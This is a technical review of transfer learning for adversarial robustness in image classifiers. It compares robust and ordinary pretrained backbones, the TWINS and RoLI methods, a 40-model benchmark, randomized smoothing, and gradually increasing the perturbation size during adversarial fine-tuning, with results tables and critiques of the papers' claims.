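*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) addresses overfitting in adversarial training. Networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 could classify 100% of their training images correctly under attack but only 45.8% of the test images. Earlier work had suggested that closing this gap might take far more data for the same task, but Hendrycks and colleagues tried data from a different task.

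They adversarially trained a wide ResNet on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, then adversarially fine-tuned all its weights on CIFAR for five epochs. The table gives the percentage clean accuracy and the percentage robust accuracy under a 20-step ℓ∞ attack with ε = 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean / robust | CIFAR-100, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from scratch | 96.0 / 0.0 | 81.0 / 0.0 |
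| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3 / 45.8 | 59.1 / 24.3 |
| Adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning | 87.1 / 57.4 | 59.2 / 33.5 |

Robust accuracy rose by 11.6 and 9.2 points with almost no change in clean accuracy. Adversarially training only a new final layer gave robust accuracies of 46.6% and 26.1%, slightly better than adversarially training the whole network from scratch. The gain didn't depend on pretraining on similar objects. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10, the robust accuracy of a smaller network fell by only about one point.

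These results show that adversarial pretraining beats no pretraining, which is weaker than the head-start claim. Hendrycks and colleagues mention only in passing that pretraining without adversarial examples gave no substantial robustness. The networks trained from scratch also had more time to overfit, since they trained for 100 epochs, so part of the gain may come from the fine-tuning being short.

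### Keeping the source model's batch statistics

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) made the missing comparison in *TWINS*, adversarially fine-tuning all the weights of a ResNet-50 from three starting points: random weights, an ordinary ImageNet model, and Salman and colleagues' robust ImageNet model, trained with ℓ∞ ε = 4/255. They fine-tuned with ε = 8/255. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images and under a ten-step PGD attack with the same ε.

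| Starting point | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 (birds) | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 48.99 / 31.78 | 12.38 / 3.73 | 7.27 / 3.59 |
| Ordinary source model | 64.66 / 39.86 | 53.30 / 19.68 | 41.99 / 13.32 |
| Robust source model | 75.90 / 48.37 | 65.74 / 26.60 | 60.09 / 19.80 |

The robust model beats the ordinary one by 6 to 9 points in robust accuracy and by 11 to 18 points in clean accuracy. But the ordinary model still reaches about 70% to 80% of the robust model's robust accuracy on every dataset, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that robust pretraining is "indispensable to downstream robustness" is stronger than their results justify.

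Liu and colleagues then tried two ways to preserve more of the source model's robustness during adversarial fine-tuning. They either added the penalty that Shafahi and colleagues had used in ordinary adaptation, which keeps the new features close to the old ones, or kept training on some of the pretraining images. Neither method improved clean or robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Caltech-256, both raised clean accuracy slightly but lowered robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues suspected that both methods kept the network too close to its starting point.

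TWINS preserves only the batch normalisation statistics from robust pretraining. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each feature and divides by a standard deviation. Ordinary training calculates both from the current batch of images. TWINS runs two versions of the network, which share all their weights but normalise differently. The Adaptive Net uses statistics from the current batch, while the Frozen Net uses those from robust pretraining.

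For each batch, PGD attacks the Adaptive Net. TWINS then gives half of the adversarial examples to each version and adds the two losses:

$$\sum_{i\in A} L\big(f_a(x'_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{i\in F} L\big(f_f(x'_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here A and F are the two halves of the batch, f_a and f_f are the Adaptive and Frozen Nets, and x′ is an adversarial example. The weight λ sets the influence of the Frozen Net. Splitting the batch keeps the amount of computation close to that of plain adversarial training, and only the Adaptive Net is needed after training.

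The Frozen Net also changes how the weights learn. In an ordinary batch normalisation layer, doubling all the weights that feed a feature doubles both the feature and its standard deviation, so the output stays the same. Only the direction u of the weight vector w matters, and the gradients satisfy

$$\|\nabla_w L\| = \frac{\|\nabla_u L\|}{\|w\|}$$

Halving the weights therefore doubles the gradient, even though the network's predictions haven't changed. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, which makes the updates larger and noisier without making them more useful. With fixed statistics, the gradient no longer scales this way. Liu and colleagues found that TWINS had larger gradients than plain adversarial training, usually with less relative variation, and moved away from its starting weights faster.

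TWINS also reduced robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images peaks and then falls as training continues. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell 2.9 points between the best epoch and the last with plain adversarial fine-tuning, but only 0.5 with TWINS. Replacing the pretrained statistics with means of zero and standard deviations of one lowered both clean and robust accuracy, though TWINS still beat plain adversarial fine-tuning on some measures for some datasets. So the benefit seems to come partly from the pretrained statistics and partly from the smoother training.

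TWINS improved modestly on plain adversarial training, raising clean accuracy by 2.2 points and robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.2 points on average over five datasets. Robust accuracy fell slightly on Caltech-256 and CUB-200. The largest gain was 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, but a comparison of source models shows that the baseline there was unusually weak, which may explain part of the gain. The figures below are clean and AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100, in per cent, with the fine-tuning ε fixed at 8/255.

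| Source ε (ℓ∞) | Plain adversarial fine-tuning | TWINS |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 65.47 / 24.76 | 68.55 / 25.97 |
| 2/255 | 67.08 / 25.79 | 70.45 / 26.62 |
| 4/255 | 69.48 / 23.47 | 70.72 / 26.73 |
| 8/255 | 69.93 / 27.71 | 72.59 / 28.62 |

At the other three values of source ε, TWINS gains only 0.8 to 1.2 points of robust accuracy. The plain result at 4/255 doesn't fit the pattern of results at nearby values, and Liu and colleagues used that source ε in their main experiments.

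The same table suggests that a larger source ε suits adversarial fine-tuning. A source ε of 8/255 gave the best clean and robust accuracy with both methods, whereas Salman and colleagues found it too large for ordinary full fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. The source ε that worked best for clean accuracy is therefore worth rechecking before training on adversarial examples. This evidence covers only one dataset of small images, though, and a large source ε may still hurt where fine detail matters.

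### Training the final layer first

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, extended the comparison to vision transformers and to methods that update only part of the network. Besides full fine-tuning and linear probing, they tested LoRA, Adapter, a bias-only method like BitFit, and visual prompt tuning (VPT), which adds a few trainable inputs to every layer. The robust source models were trained at ε = 4/255, and adversarial fine-tuning used ε = 8/255.

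The table gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent for Swin-B, a transformer that compares patches within local windows. The attack is ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary source | CIFAR-10, robust source | Caltech-256, ordinary source | Caltech-256, robust source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 87.5 / 51.8 | 93.0 / 59.1 | 62.7 / 34.8 | 77.4 / 49.1 |
| Adapter | 70.3 / 32.8 | 90.2 / 55.7 | 41.5 / 10.3 | 80.2 / 52.7 |
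| LoRA | 80.6 / 47.7 | 90.0 / 56.9 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 77.0 / 50.3 |
| Bias only | 62.3 / 35.0 | 90.3 / 56.9 | 1.4 / 1.4 | 79.5 / 52.4 |
| VPT | 66.9 / 35.1 | 90.2 / 57.4 | 45.2 / 18.4 | 79.7 / 53.1 |
| Linear probing | 42.1 / 1.6 | 84.2 / 37.3 | 25.9 / 0.6 | 81.8 / 54.5 |

The robust source model does better than the ordinary one in every comparison, by the smallest margin with full fine-tuning. A linear probe can't change an ordinary backbone's fragile features, so the resulting model has almost no robustness even though the probe trains on adversarial examples. Two of the Caltech-256 runs from the ordinary model failed, with clean accuracy below 2%. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* also describes this problem.

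More pretraining data didn't make up for the lack of adversarial pretraining in these tests. Hua and colleagues also tried CLIP, which was trained on a very large set of captioned images. After full adversarial fine-tuning, the CLIP version of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, had a robust accuracy of 45.3% on CIFAR-10 and 5.3% on Caltech-256. The version adversarially pretrained on ImageNet reached 51.6% and 36.7%.

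With a robust source model, linear probing is the most robust method on Caltech-256 and the least robust on CIFAR-10. Hua and colleagues explained this by separating inherited robustness from robustness learned on the new task. On Caltech-256, Swin-B had a robust accuracy of 47.1% after linear probing on ordinary images, and training the probe on adversarial examples raised it to 54.5%. Full fine-tuning on ordinary images reduced robust accuracy to only 0.2%, so nearly all of the 49.1% that the model reached with adversarial full fine-tuning was learned on the new task.

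This led to robust linear initialisation (RoLI), which has two stages:

1. Freeze the robust backbone and train the new final layer on adversarial examples.
2. Start from that layer and continue adversarial fine-tuning, with all or some of the backbone's weights free to change.

At the start of training, a random final layer causes large and mostly meaningless updates to the backbone, which can damage its robust features. After the first stage of RoLI, the final layer already fits those features, so the backbone needs to change less. The table shows Swin-B's clean accuracy and its robust accuracy under the same PGD attack, in per cent.

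| Dataset | Adversarial linear probe | Full fine-tuning, random final layer | Full fine-tuning with RoLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.16 / 37.30 | 93.02 / 59.12 | 94.18 / 60.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.65 / 25.46 | 74.36 / 35.62 | 76.25 / 37.38 |
| Caltech-256 | 81.79 / 54.47 | 77.35 / 49.13 | 83.78 / 55.42 |
| CUB-200 | 69.88 / 24.56 | 70.83 / 31.55 | 74.28 / 32.03 |
| Stanford Dogs | 91.55 / 45.45 | 65.85 / 24.79 | 91.55 / 45.57 |

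RoLI improves full fine-tuning on all five datasets, by 6.2 points of robust accuracy on average, but the average gain falls to 2.6 points without Stanford Dogs. On that dataset, the RoLI model has the same clean accuracy as the linear probe and almost the same robust accuracy. The second stage therefore changed almost nothing, and the 21-point gain comes from keeping the features mostly unchanged. Stanford Dogs also takes its photographs from ImageNet, so the source model may have trained on many of the test images.

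AutoAttack gave similar results, but also showed a limit to the robustness of the frozen features. On Stanford Dogs, the adversarial linear probe had a robust accuracy of 73.5% at ε = 4/255, compared with 68.5% for Adapter with a random final layer. At 8/255, Adapter did better, with 36.3% compared with 30.9% for the probe. The backbone had been trained only against perturbations of up to 4/255, so it makes sense that the robustness inherited from it declines beyond that size.

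The first stage adds a second round of adversarial training, but training its probe on ordinary images instead takes less computation and keeps much of the benefit. On Caltech-256, this gave a final robust accuracy of 52.9%, compared with 49.1% from a random final layer and 55.4% from RoLI.

Hua and colleagues also proposed a way to predict when an adversarial linear probe will do well. It compares linear probing with full fine-tuning on ordinary images:

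$$\frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{fine-tuning accuracy}}{\text{fine-tuning accuracy}}$$

For Swin-B this comes to −3% on Caltech-256 and −8% on CIFAR-10. The same ratio for robust accuracy after adversarial training is +11% and −37%, respectively. Across 51 models on five datasets, the two ratios had a correlation of 0.90. A practitioner could therefore run the less compute-intensive comparison first and favour the adversarial probe if the two methods perform about equally. The correlation probably overstates how well this would work on a new dataset, because it pairs every probe with every fine-tuned model on the same dataset. Eleven CIFAR-10 models provide 30 of the points, and all the points come from only five datasets.

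### Is the gain in accuracy or in robustness?

Robust accuracy can rise because a model resists attacks better or because it classifies more unaltered images correctly. In *A Study of the Effects of Transfer Learning on Adversarial Robustness*, Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2024) studied supervised and self-supervised pretraining on twelve downstream tasks with varying amounts of data. They concluded that transfer learning improves robust accuracy by raising clean accuracy, and that robustness does not pass directly from the source task to the new one.

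The table gives a rough check based on the results of Liu and colleagues and Hua and colleagues. It shows the percentage of correctly classified images that withstood the attack after full adversarial fine-tuning, calculated by dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary source model | Robust source model |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Caltech-256 | 62 | 64 |
| ResNet-50, CUB-200 | 37 | 40 |
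| ResNet-50, Stanford Dogs | 32 | 33 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 57 | 58 |
| ViT-B, Caltech-256 | 49 | 52 |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 59 | 64 |
| Swin-B, Caltech-256 | 55 | 64 |

For ResNet-50 and ViT-B, the shares are nearly equal, so most of the robust model's lead comes from higher clean accuracy. On Stanford Dogs, for example, clean accuracy accounts for about 5.7 points of the 6.5-point lead. For Swin-B, it accounts for only about half of the lead.

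But a source model with good clean accuracy would not necessarily do as well. Salman and colleagues found a gap of only about one point between the best robust and ordinary models after ordinary full fine-tuning on Caltech-256. Liu and colleagues found a gap of 11 points in clean accuracy after adversarial fine-tuning. The ordinary model loses much more accuracy when it has to learn robustness, and robust pretraining avoids that extra loss.

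The conclusion of Vaishnavi and colleagues also doesn't fit every case. Hendrycks and colleagues raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11.6 points while clean accuracy stayed the same. Linear probing keeps the backbone fixed, so the backbone's robustness must come from the source model. With linear probing of Swin-B on CIFAR-10, 4% of correctly classified images withstood the attack with the ordinary backbone and 44% with the robust one.

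Vaishnavi and colleagues drew the same conclusion about certified robustness, which rests on a proof that no perturbation within a limit can change the answer. One way to obtain such a proof is randomised smoothing. The classifier sees many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise added, and the most common answer wins. If the winning class has probability p, which must be above one half, no change with an ℓ2 length below

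$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, r is about 0.64. In practice, p is an estimate from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

Randomized smoothing needs a network that stays accurate on noisy images, and there is some evidence that this ability transfers. *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes a model pretrained on ImageNet with noise of mixed strengths and then fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-100 images for one epoch.

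In *Exploring Transferability for Randomized Smoothing*, a model pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned for one epoch on CIFAR-100 had the best certified accuracy at ℓ2 ε = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 among the models compared, along with high clean accuracy. Since the CIFAR-100 images contained no noise, the model's tolerance to noise must have come from pretraining. But the other models were trained from scratch, so better general features from ImageNet probably helped too. One epoch of fine-tuning also leaves little time for a model to lose what it learned in pretraining.

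### A benchmark of 40 source models

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares many more source models and reaches a less favourable conclusion about robust pretraining. It covers 40 pretrained backbones with 5 to 90 million parameters. Five are robust, all trained on ImageNet-1k, the standard 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. The other 35 had various kinds of ordinary pretraining, some on much larger datasets.

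The benchmark combines each backbone with two losses (plain adversarial training and TRADES) and three protocols: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for five epochs, and linear probing for 50 epochs. With six datasets, this gives 1,440 configurations, all trained at ℓ∞ ε = 4/255. The datasets are small, ranging from 1,020 training images (Flowers) to 6,922 (Cars). The other four are Aircraft, Pets, Caltech-101 and Land-Use, a set of satellite images.

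There are five tests for each fine-tuned model: clean images, ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and common corruptions such as blur, noise and snow. Two scores combine the results. The sum score adds up the accuracies, each between 0 and 1, over the five tests and six datasets, so the maximum is 30. The Borda score ranks the 80 combinations of backbone and loss on each of the 30 pairs of test and dataset, and gives more points for higher ranks.

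| Protocol | Best sum score, ordinary source | Best sum score, robust source | Best Borda rank of a robust source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 50 epochs | 19.79 | 16.63 | 9 |
| Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | 7.27 | 7.73 | 1 |
| Linear probing, 50 epochs | 8.11 | 9.13 | 1 |

With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best model by both scores is a ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, with ordinary pretraining on ImageNet-22k (a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes) and TRADES as the fine-tuning loss. It averages 66% accuracy over the 30 tests, compared with 55% for the best robust source model.

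With five epochs or linear probing, robust source models take the top three places by Borda score. By sum score they still come first, but an ordinary model is second in both cases. All these scores are far below those from 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. (The paper describes 19.79 as 61% higher than the best five-epoch score of 7.73, but it is about 2.6 times as high. The five-epoch score is 61% lower.)

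The five-epoch protocol also involves only about 5 to 35 weight updates, because the batch size is 1,042, which is more than the whole Flowers training set. The advantage of a robust source model under this protocol is therefore measured very early in training.

The Borda score can be misleading when accuracies are this low. With linear probing, EfficientNet-B0 with TRADES ranks tenth, one place above a Swin-B, although its sum score is 0.54 and the Swin-B's is 8.00. A model that gave the same answer to every image would get almost exactly 0.54 too. Such a model keeps its chance-level accuracy under any attack, while an accurate but fragile model can fall to zero and rank below it. The sum score is a better guide here, but two of the five tests are clean images and corruptions, so a model with no resistance to attacks could still score up to 12.

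### The same network with and without robust pretraining

The winner's lead may come from its larger pretraining dataset. For a fairer comparison, the next table pairs each robust source model with an ordinary version of the same network, both pretrained on ImageNet-1k. It lists the ordinary model's sum score first and the robust model's second, using whichever of the two losses gave each model the better score. The scores come from the benchmark's detailed results. DeiT-Small is a vision transformer.

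| Network | Full fine-tuning, 50 epochs | Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 16.4 / 16.6 | 6.4 / 3.4 | 5.6 / 3.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 15.6 / 14.7 | 5.5 / 7.7 | 4.4 / 7.6 |
| ViT-Base | 12.5 / 9.3 | 4.2 / 2.9 | 4.3 / 1.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 8.9 / 11.8 | 3.3 / 6.6 | 3.5 / 6.2 |
| DeiT-Small | 8.4 / 13.2 | 5.4 / 3.8 | 3.0 / 9.1 |

After 50 epochs of fine-tuning, the robust and ordinary versions of ConvNeXt-Base score about the same. Pretraining on ImageNet-22k raises the ordinary version's score by more than three points, so the size of the pretraining dataset explains the winner's lead better than any harm from robust pretraining does. The benchmark doesn't include a robust model pretrained on ImageNet-22k, so we can't tell from it how one would perform.

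The robust version beats the ordinary one for three of the five networks with 50 epochs, two with five epochs and three with linear probing. These results support robust pretraining under tight limits much less strongly than the Borda rankings do. The two versions also aren't perfectly matched, because different groups trained them with different methods.

Some of the low scores look like training failures. The robust ViT-Base scores 1.7 with linear probing, which corresponds to an average accuracy of about 6%, including on clean images. Hua and colleagues trained an adversarial linear probe on a robust ViT-B and got 79% clean and 48% robust accuracy on Caltech-256. The difference in datasets alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

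### Attacks and corruptions not used in training

All the configurations train against ℓ∞ attacks only, so the ℓ2, ℓ1 and corruption tests show how far that robustness extends. On Caltech-101 and Land-Use, the best configurations exceed 80% accuracy on all five tests. On these two datasets, training against one kind of perturbation also protected well against several others at the sizes tested.

The benchmark uses Spearman's rank correlation to measure how similarly each pair of tests ranks the configurations. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and its absolute value averages 0.80 across all pairs for 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. Accuracy on clean images is most closely related to accuracy on corrupted images and least closely to accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, so it is an unreliable basis for choosing a model that must resist ℓ1 attacks.

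Robust source models average 0.71 on this measure, compared with 0.78 for models with ordinary supervised pretraining on one dataset. Networks that mix convolution and attention have the highest average of the three architecture types, at 0.87. These differences are hard to interpret. Taking absolute values counts a strong negative correlation as consistency, even though it would mean that models more resistant to one perturbation were less resistant to another. The groups also differ in size, with only ten robust configurations and four that combine supervised with self-supervised pretraining. With only four, high correlations can easily arise by chance. Even a true correlation of 1 would show only that models that do better on one test also do better on the other, not that any of them is robust.

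### Changing the loss between the two stages

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* also suggests fine-tuning with a different adversarial loss from the one used in pretraining. With 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, the best configuration with a robust source model used a different loss from pretraining on five of the six datasets (reported p = 0.041).

The evidence is weaker than that. If both choices were equally likely to win, at least five wins out of six would happen about 11% of the time. Average performance also did not differ significantly between configurations that changed the loss and those that kept it.

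Even if changing the loss between pretraining and fine-tuning clearly helped, the reason could be that TRADES is the better loss for fine-tuning. All five robust source models were pretrained with plain adversarial training, so changing the loss always meant fine-tuning with TRADES. In this benchmark, TRADES also tends to do better with ordinary source models, which have no earlier adversarial loss to change. Separating the two explanations would require source models pretrained with TRADES. If plain adversarial training worked better for fine-tuning those models, the change itself would matter.

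### Is robust pretraining indispensable?

A robust source model is close to indispensable for linear probing, at least at a fine-tuning ε of 8/255. The ordinary backbones that Hua and colleagues tested never exceeded 2% robust accuracy, while the robust ones ranged from 36% to 54%. A robust source model is not indispensable for full fine-tuning. Seven direct comparisons by Liu and colleagues and Hua and colleagues favour the robust source model, but the ordinary one always gains substantial robustness as well. In the benchmark, eight configurations with ordinary source models rank above the best configuration with a robust one.

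The difference in ε may explain part of this disagreement. Both earlier studies fine-tuned at 8/255, while the benchmark used 4/255, which requires less change from an ordinary model. The choice of ordinary model also matters. The CLIP version of ViT-B performed badly in Hua and colleagues' experiments, but a ConvNeXt-Base pretrained in a similar way has the second-highest sum score in the benchmark, at 19.40. The CLIP version of ViT-Base scores only 12.83 there, so architecture seems to matter at least as much as pretraining on captioned images.

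The benchmark's results may not hold for larger datasets or models. None of its training sets has more than 7,000 images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000, and none of its networks has more than about 90 million parameters. The benchmark tuned every configuration for the same amount of computing time instead of the same number of trials, so it could test more settings for small networks than for large ones. This makes comparisons between sizes less reliable. Two versions of the same network should have had similar numbers of trials, but each had few, so a difference in their results may only mean that tuning found a workable learning rate for one and not the other.

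A practitioner who can run long full fine-tuning should therefore try both a robust source model and the strongest ordinary one available, and compare them under attack on validation images. If the backbone must stay frozen, the robust model is the better first choice.

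## Setting the perturbation size and the attack during adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning from an ordinary source model can fail almost completely if training uses the full perturbation size ε from the first epoch. Starting at ε = 0 and raising it gradually prevents most of these failures, but can lower robust accuracy when a fixed ε already works. The number of attack steps matters less, at least with a robust source model, where one step gives nearly the same robust accuracy as seven in about a quarter of the time.

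### Failures at a fixed ε

*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* compares a fixed fine-tuning ε with one that rises during training. It covers six non-robust source models: Swin-B, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-Base, ResNet-50, and CLIP versions of ViT-B and ConvNeXt-Base. The researchers adversarially fine-tuned all the weights for 50 epochs on Aircraft, Caltech-256, Cars, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs. They used seven APGD steps per batch, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 or 8/255, and measured robust accuracy with ten APGD steps at the same limit.

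With ε fixed at 4/255, Swin-B reaches 80.0% clean accuracy on Caltech-256 but only 7.7% on Aircraft, where it must distinguish 100 similar aircraft variants. Ordinary fine-tuning gives about 80% on Aircraft, so the dataset isn't too hard for the network. From that level, clean accuracy on Aircraft falls by 14 points at ε = 1/255, 37 at 2/255, 64 at 3/255 and 72 at 4/255. On Caltech-256, it falls by only 11 points at 4/255.

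Whether a fixed ε works depends on the source model as well as the dataset. Swin-B does better on CUB-200 than on Stanford Dogs (72.3% against 61.9%), while ViT-B does worse on CUB-200 than on Stanford Dogs (42.8% against 56.4%). On Cars, a ConvNeXt with ordinary supervised pretraining reaches 69.6%, but one with CLIP pretraining reaches only 2.8%.

### The delayed start of learning

During adversarial fine-tuning, validation accuracy can stay near chance for much of the run, whereas in ordinary fine-tuning it starts to rise in the first epoch. The study's threshold for the start of learning is 5% validation accuracy. With a fixed perturbation size of 4/255, Swin-B passes this threshold around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Some runs never pass it.

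The training losses suggest why. For about the first 20 epochs on Cars, Swin-B's loss is almost the same on clean and attacked images, and neither falls much, as would happen if the network barely responded to its input. An ordinary backbone has fragile features, and the new final layer is random, so a full-strength attack can remove most of the features' information about the class. The quickest way to limit the loss is then to give every class a similar probability, whatever the image. *LORE*, by Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, also describes instability early in adversarial fine-tuning, followed by lower clean accuracy.

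A later start is associated with lower final validation accuracy. The researchers calculated the correlation between the delay and this accuracy across values of ε, separately for Swin-B and ViT-B on each dataset. The ten correlations range from −0.86 to −0.98.

The study doesn't establish whether the delay causes the loss of accuracy. A larger ε both lengthens the delay and makes the task harder, so the delay and the loss of accuracy would be strongly correlated even if the delay itself did no harm. Extending the fixed-ε runs until each had trained for 50 epochs after learning began would test this directly. If their accuracy still fell short, something other than lost time would be responsible.

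### Raising ε gradually

The proposed remedy is to learn the task first and add robustness later. If ε_g is the target perturbation size and t is the epoch, the schedule is

$$\varepsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\,\varepsilon_g & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] \varepsilon_g & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

Training is non-adversarial until epoch T₁. The perturbation size ε then increases linearly from zero, reaches its target at epoch T₂, and stays there for the rest of the run. The study uses T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. With a target of 4/255, ε at epoch 20 is (20 − 12)/(37 − 12) = 0.32 of the target, or 1.28/255.

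Both values come from Swin-B on Aircraft, which failed worst at a fixed ε. The network had reached 90% of its final validation accuracy by epoch 11, and the average delay at a fixed ε was about 37 epochs. The researchers then used the same two values everywhere, so the other results don't depend on choosing a schedule for each dataset.

The table shows clean and robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six source models.

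| Dataset | Fixed 4/255 | Rising to 4/255 | Fixed 8/255 | Rising to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.4 / 3.5 | 69.2 / 29.8 | 2.6 / 1.8 | 64.8 / 20.5 |
| Cars | 25.7 / 14.2 | 82.4 / 45.3 | 4.7 / 2.5 | 77.3 / 28.5 |
| CUB-200 | 47.2 / 23.6 | 77.4 / 34.6 | 19.5 / 5.3 | 70.2 / 17.4 |
| Stanford Dogs | 46.0 / 18.8 | 70.8 / 21.5 | 20.0 / 5.7 | 59.0 / 8.6 |
| Caltech-256 | 65.4 / 43.0 | 81.0 / 48.9 | 50.4 / 25.7 | 75.5 / 33.6 |

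For Swin-B on Aircraft at 4/255, the schedule raises clean accuracy from 7.7% to 73.8% and robust accuracy from 4.8% to 32.0%. Clean accuracy improves in all 30 combinations of source model and dataset, at both limits. Earlier work on adversarial training from scratch found that a gradual increase helped vision transformers but did little for ResNets. In fine-tuning, ResNet-50 also benefits, with clean accuracy on Cars at 4/255 rising from 4.2% to 70.0% and robust accuracy from 2.9% to 19.3%.

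The gain in robust accuracy is less consistent. At 4/255, the fixed ε gives higher robust accuracy in 9 of the 30 combinations, by as much as 5.3 points. Four of the nine are on Stanford Dogs, three on Caltech-256 and two on CUB-200, and none involves a CLIP model. At 8/255, the fixed ε is better in three: Swin-B on Stanford Dogs, and ResNet-50 on Stanford Dogs and Caltech-256. (The paper's text says that the schedule is better in 28 of 30 cases, but its table shows 27.)

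At 4/255, these exceptions all occur where fixed-ε training already worked reasonably well. In the 17 combinations where fixed-ε training gives clean accuracy below 50%, the schedule always improves robust accuracy. In the other 13, the fixed ε gives the more robust model nine times. So the schedule mainly helps runs that would otherwise fail. Where a fixed ε works, the schedule mostly raises clean accuracy and slightly lowers robust accuracy.

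The schedule can make little difference on an easy task. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it raises Swin-B's clean accuracy at 4/255 from 97.2% to 98.6% and its robust accuracy from 85.1% to 85.5%.

The robust accuracies appear sound. The scheduled Swin-B's robust accuracy on Aircraft and Cars is at most 1.2 points lower under AutoAttack than under APGD at either perturbation limit, so there is little sign of gradient masking. The researchers didn't report this check for the other source models.

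The order of the perturbation sizes matters, as well as their average. One alternative to the schedule draws ε at random between zero and the target at each epoch, which gives the same average ε as the schedule, half the target. With a target of 4/255, random values give Swin-B only 30.1% clean and 7.9% robust accuracy on Aircraft, probably because large perturbations occur before the network has learned the task. On Caltech-256, where early attacks do less damage, random values come within about two points of the schedule on both measures.

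### How much of the failure is poor tuning?

The researchers chose the learning rate and weight decay with ε fixed, then reused them for the ε schedule, which should favour the fixed ε. However, each search lasted only 30 minutes, while a full run takes between 15 minutes and an hour, and the search method stops weak trials early. On a dataset where learning starts after epoch 30, the search could have stopped every trial before they really differed.

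The near-total failures on Aircraft, across all six source models, are still good evidence that starting at full strength is a real problem. The size of the schedule's advantage is less certain, since better tuning might reduce it.

### Expected robustness

Because the schedule often raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy, the study proposes a single score for comparing models. Expected robustness is the average accuracy over all perturbation sizes from zero to the target:

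$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

In practice, the researchers measure accuracy at steps of 1/255 and join the points with straight lines. For a target of 4/255, if A₀ is clean accuracy and A₁ to A₄ are the accuracies at 1/255 to 4/255, the score is

$$\frac{1}{4}\Big(\frac{A_0}{2}+A_1+A_2+A_3+\frac{A_4}{2}\Big)$$

The scheduled Swin-B on Cars has A₀ = 84.7 and A₄ = 43.2, which contribute half their values, 42.35 and 21.6, to the sum. Its published score is 66.4, so the three accuracies in between must add up to about 201.7, an average of 67.2, because (42.35 + 201.7 + 21.6)/4 = 66.4. If accuracy fell in a straight line from 84.7% to 43.2%, the score would be 64.0, so this model's accuracy falls more slowly at first. With a fixed ε, the score is 44.7.

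By this measure, the schedule does better in all 30 combinations at both limits. That includes ResNet-50 on Caltech-256 at 4/255, where the schedule lowers robust accuracy from 40.0% to 34.7% but raises clean accuracy from 67.5% to 76.6% and expected robustness from 53.7% to 55.7%.

Whether the scheduled model is the better choice depends on the threat. The score gives equal weight to every perturbation size, which might suit a system that faces attacks of unknown and varying strength. But an attacker who can change each pixel value by 4/255 has no reason to use less, and the fixed-ε model is better against that attacker. If most images are unaltered, clean accuracy should get more weight than the score gives it. Practitioners should check the accuracy at each ε before relying on the average.

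### Choosing when to start and finish

The researchers tried 15 schedules for Swin-B on Cars. The table shows most of them, with clean and robust accuracy in per cent. The schedule with T₁ = T₂ = 0 keeps ε fixed.

| T₁ | T₂ | Epochs at full ε | Target 4/255 | Target 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 60.2 / 31.9 | 6.5 / 3.2 |
| 0 | 12 | 38 | 67.7 / 40.2 | 36.2 / 10.5 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 82.3 / 40.3 | 75.4 / 19.9 |
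| 5 | 5 | 45 | 64.2 / 29.5 | 4.2 / 2.4 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 81.1 / 48.6 | 74.8 / 26.0 |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 84.5 / 35.9 | 80.3 / 18.0 |
| 12 | 12 | 38 | 1.9 / 1.4 | 1.3 / 1.3 |
| 12 | 30 | 20 | 83.0 / 47.3 | 78.1 / 26.6 |
| 12 | 37 | 13 | 84.7 / 43.2 | 78.0 / 23.5 |
| 12 | 50 | 0 | 84.8 / 35.8 | 81.1 / 16.6 |
| 25 | 50 | 0 | 84.3 / 24.8 | 81.0 / 12.1 |

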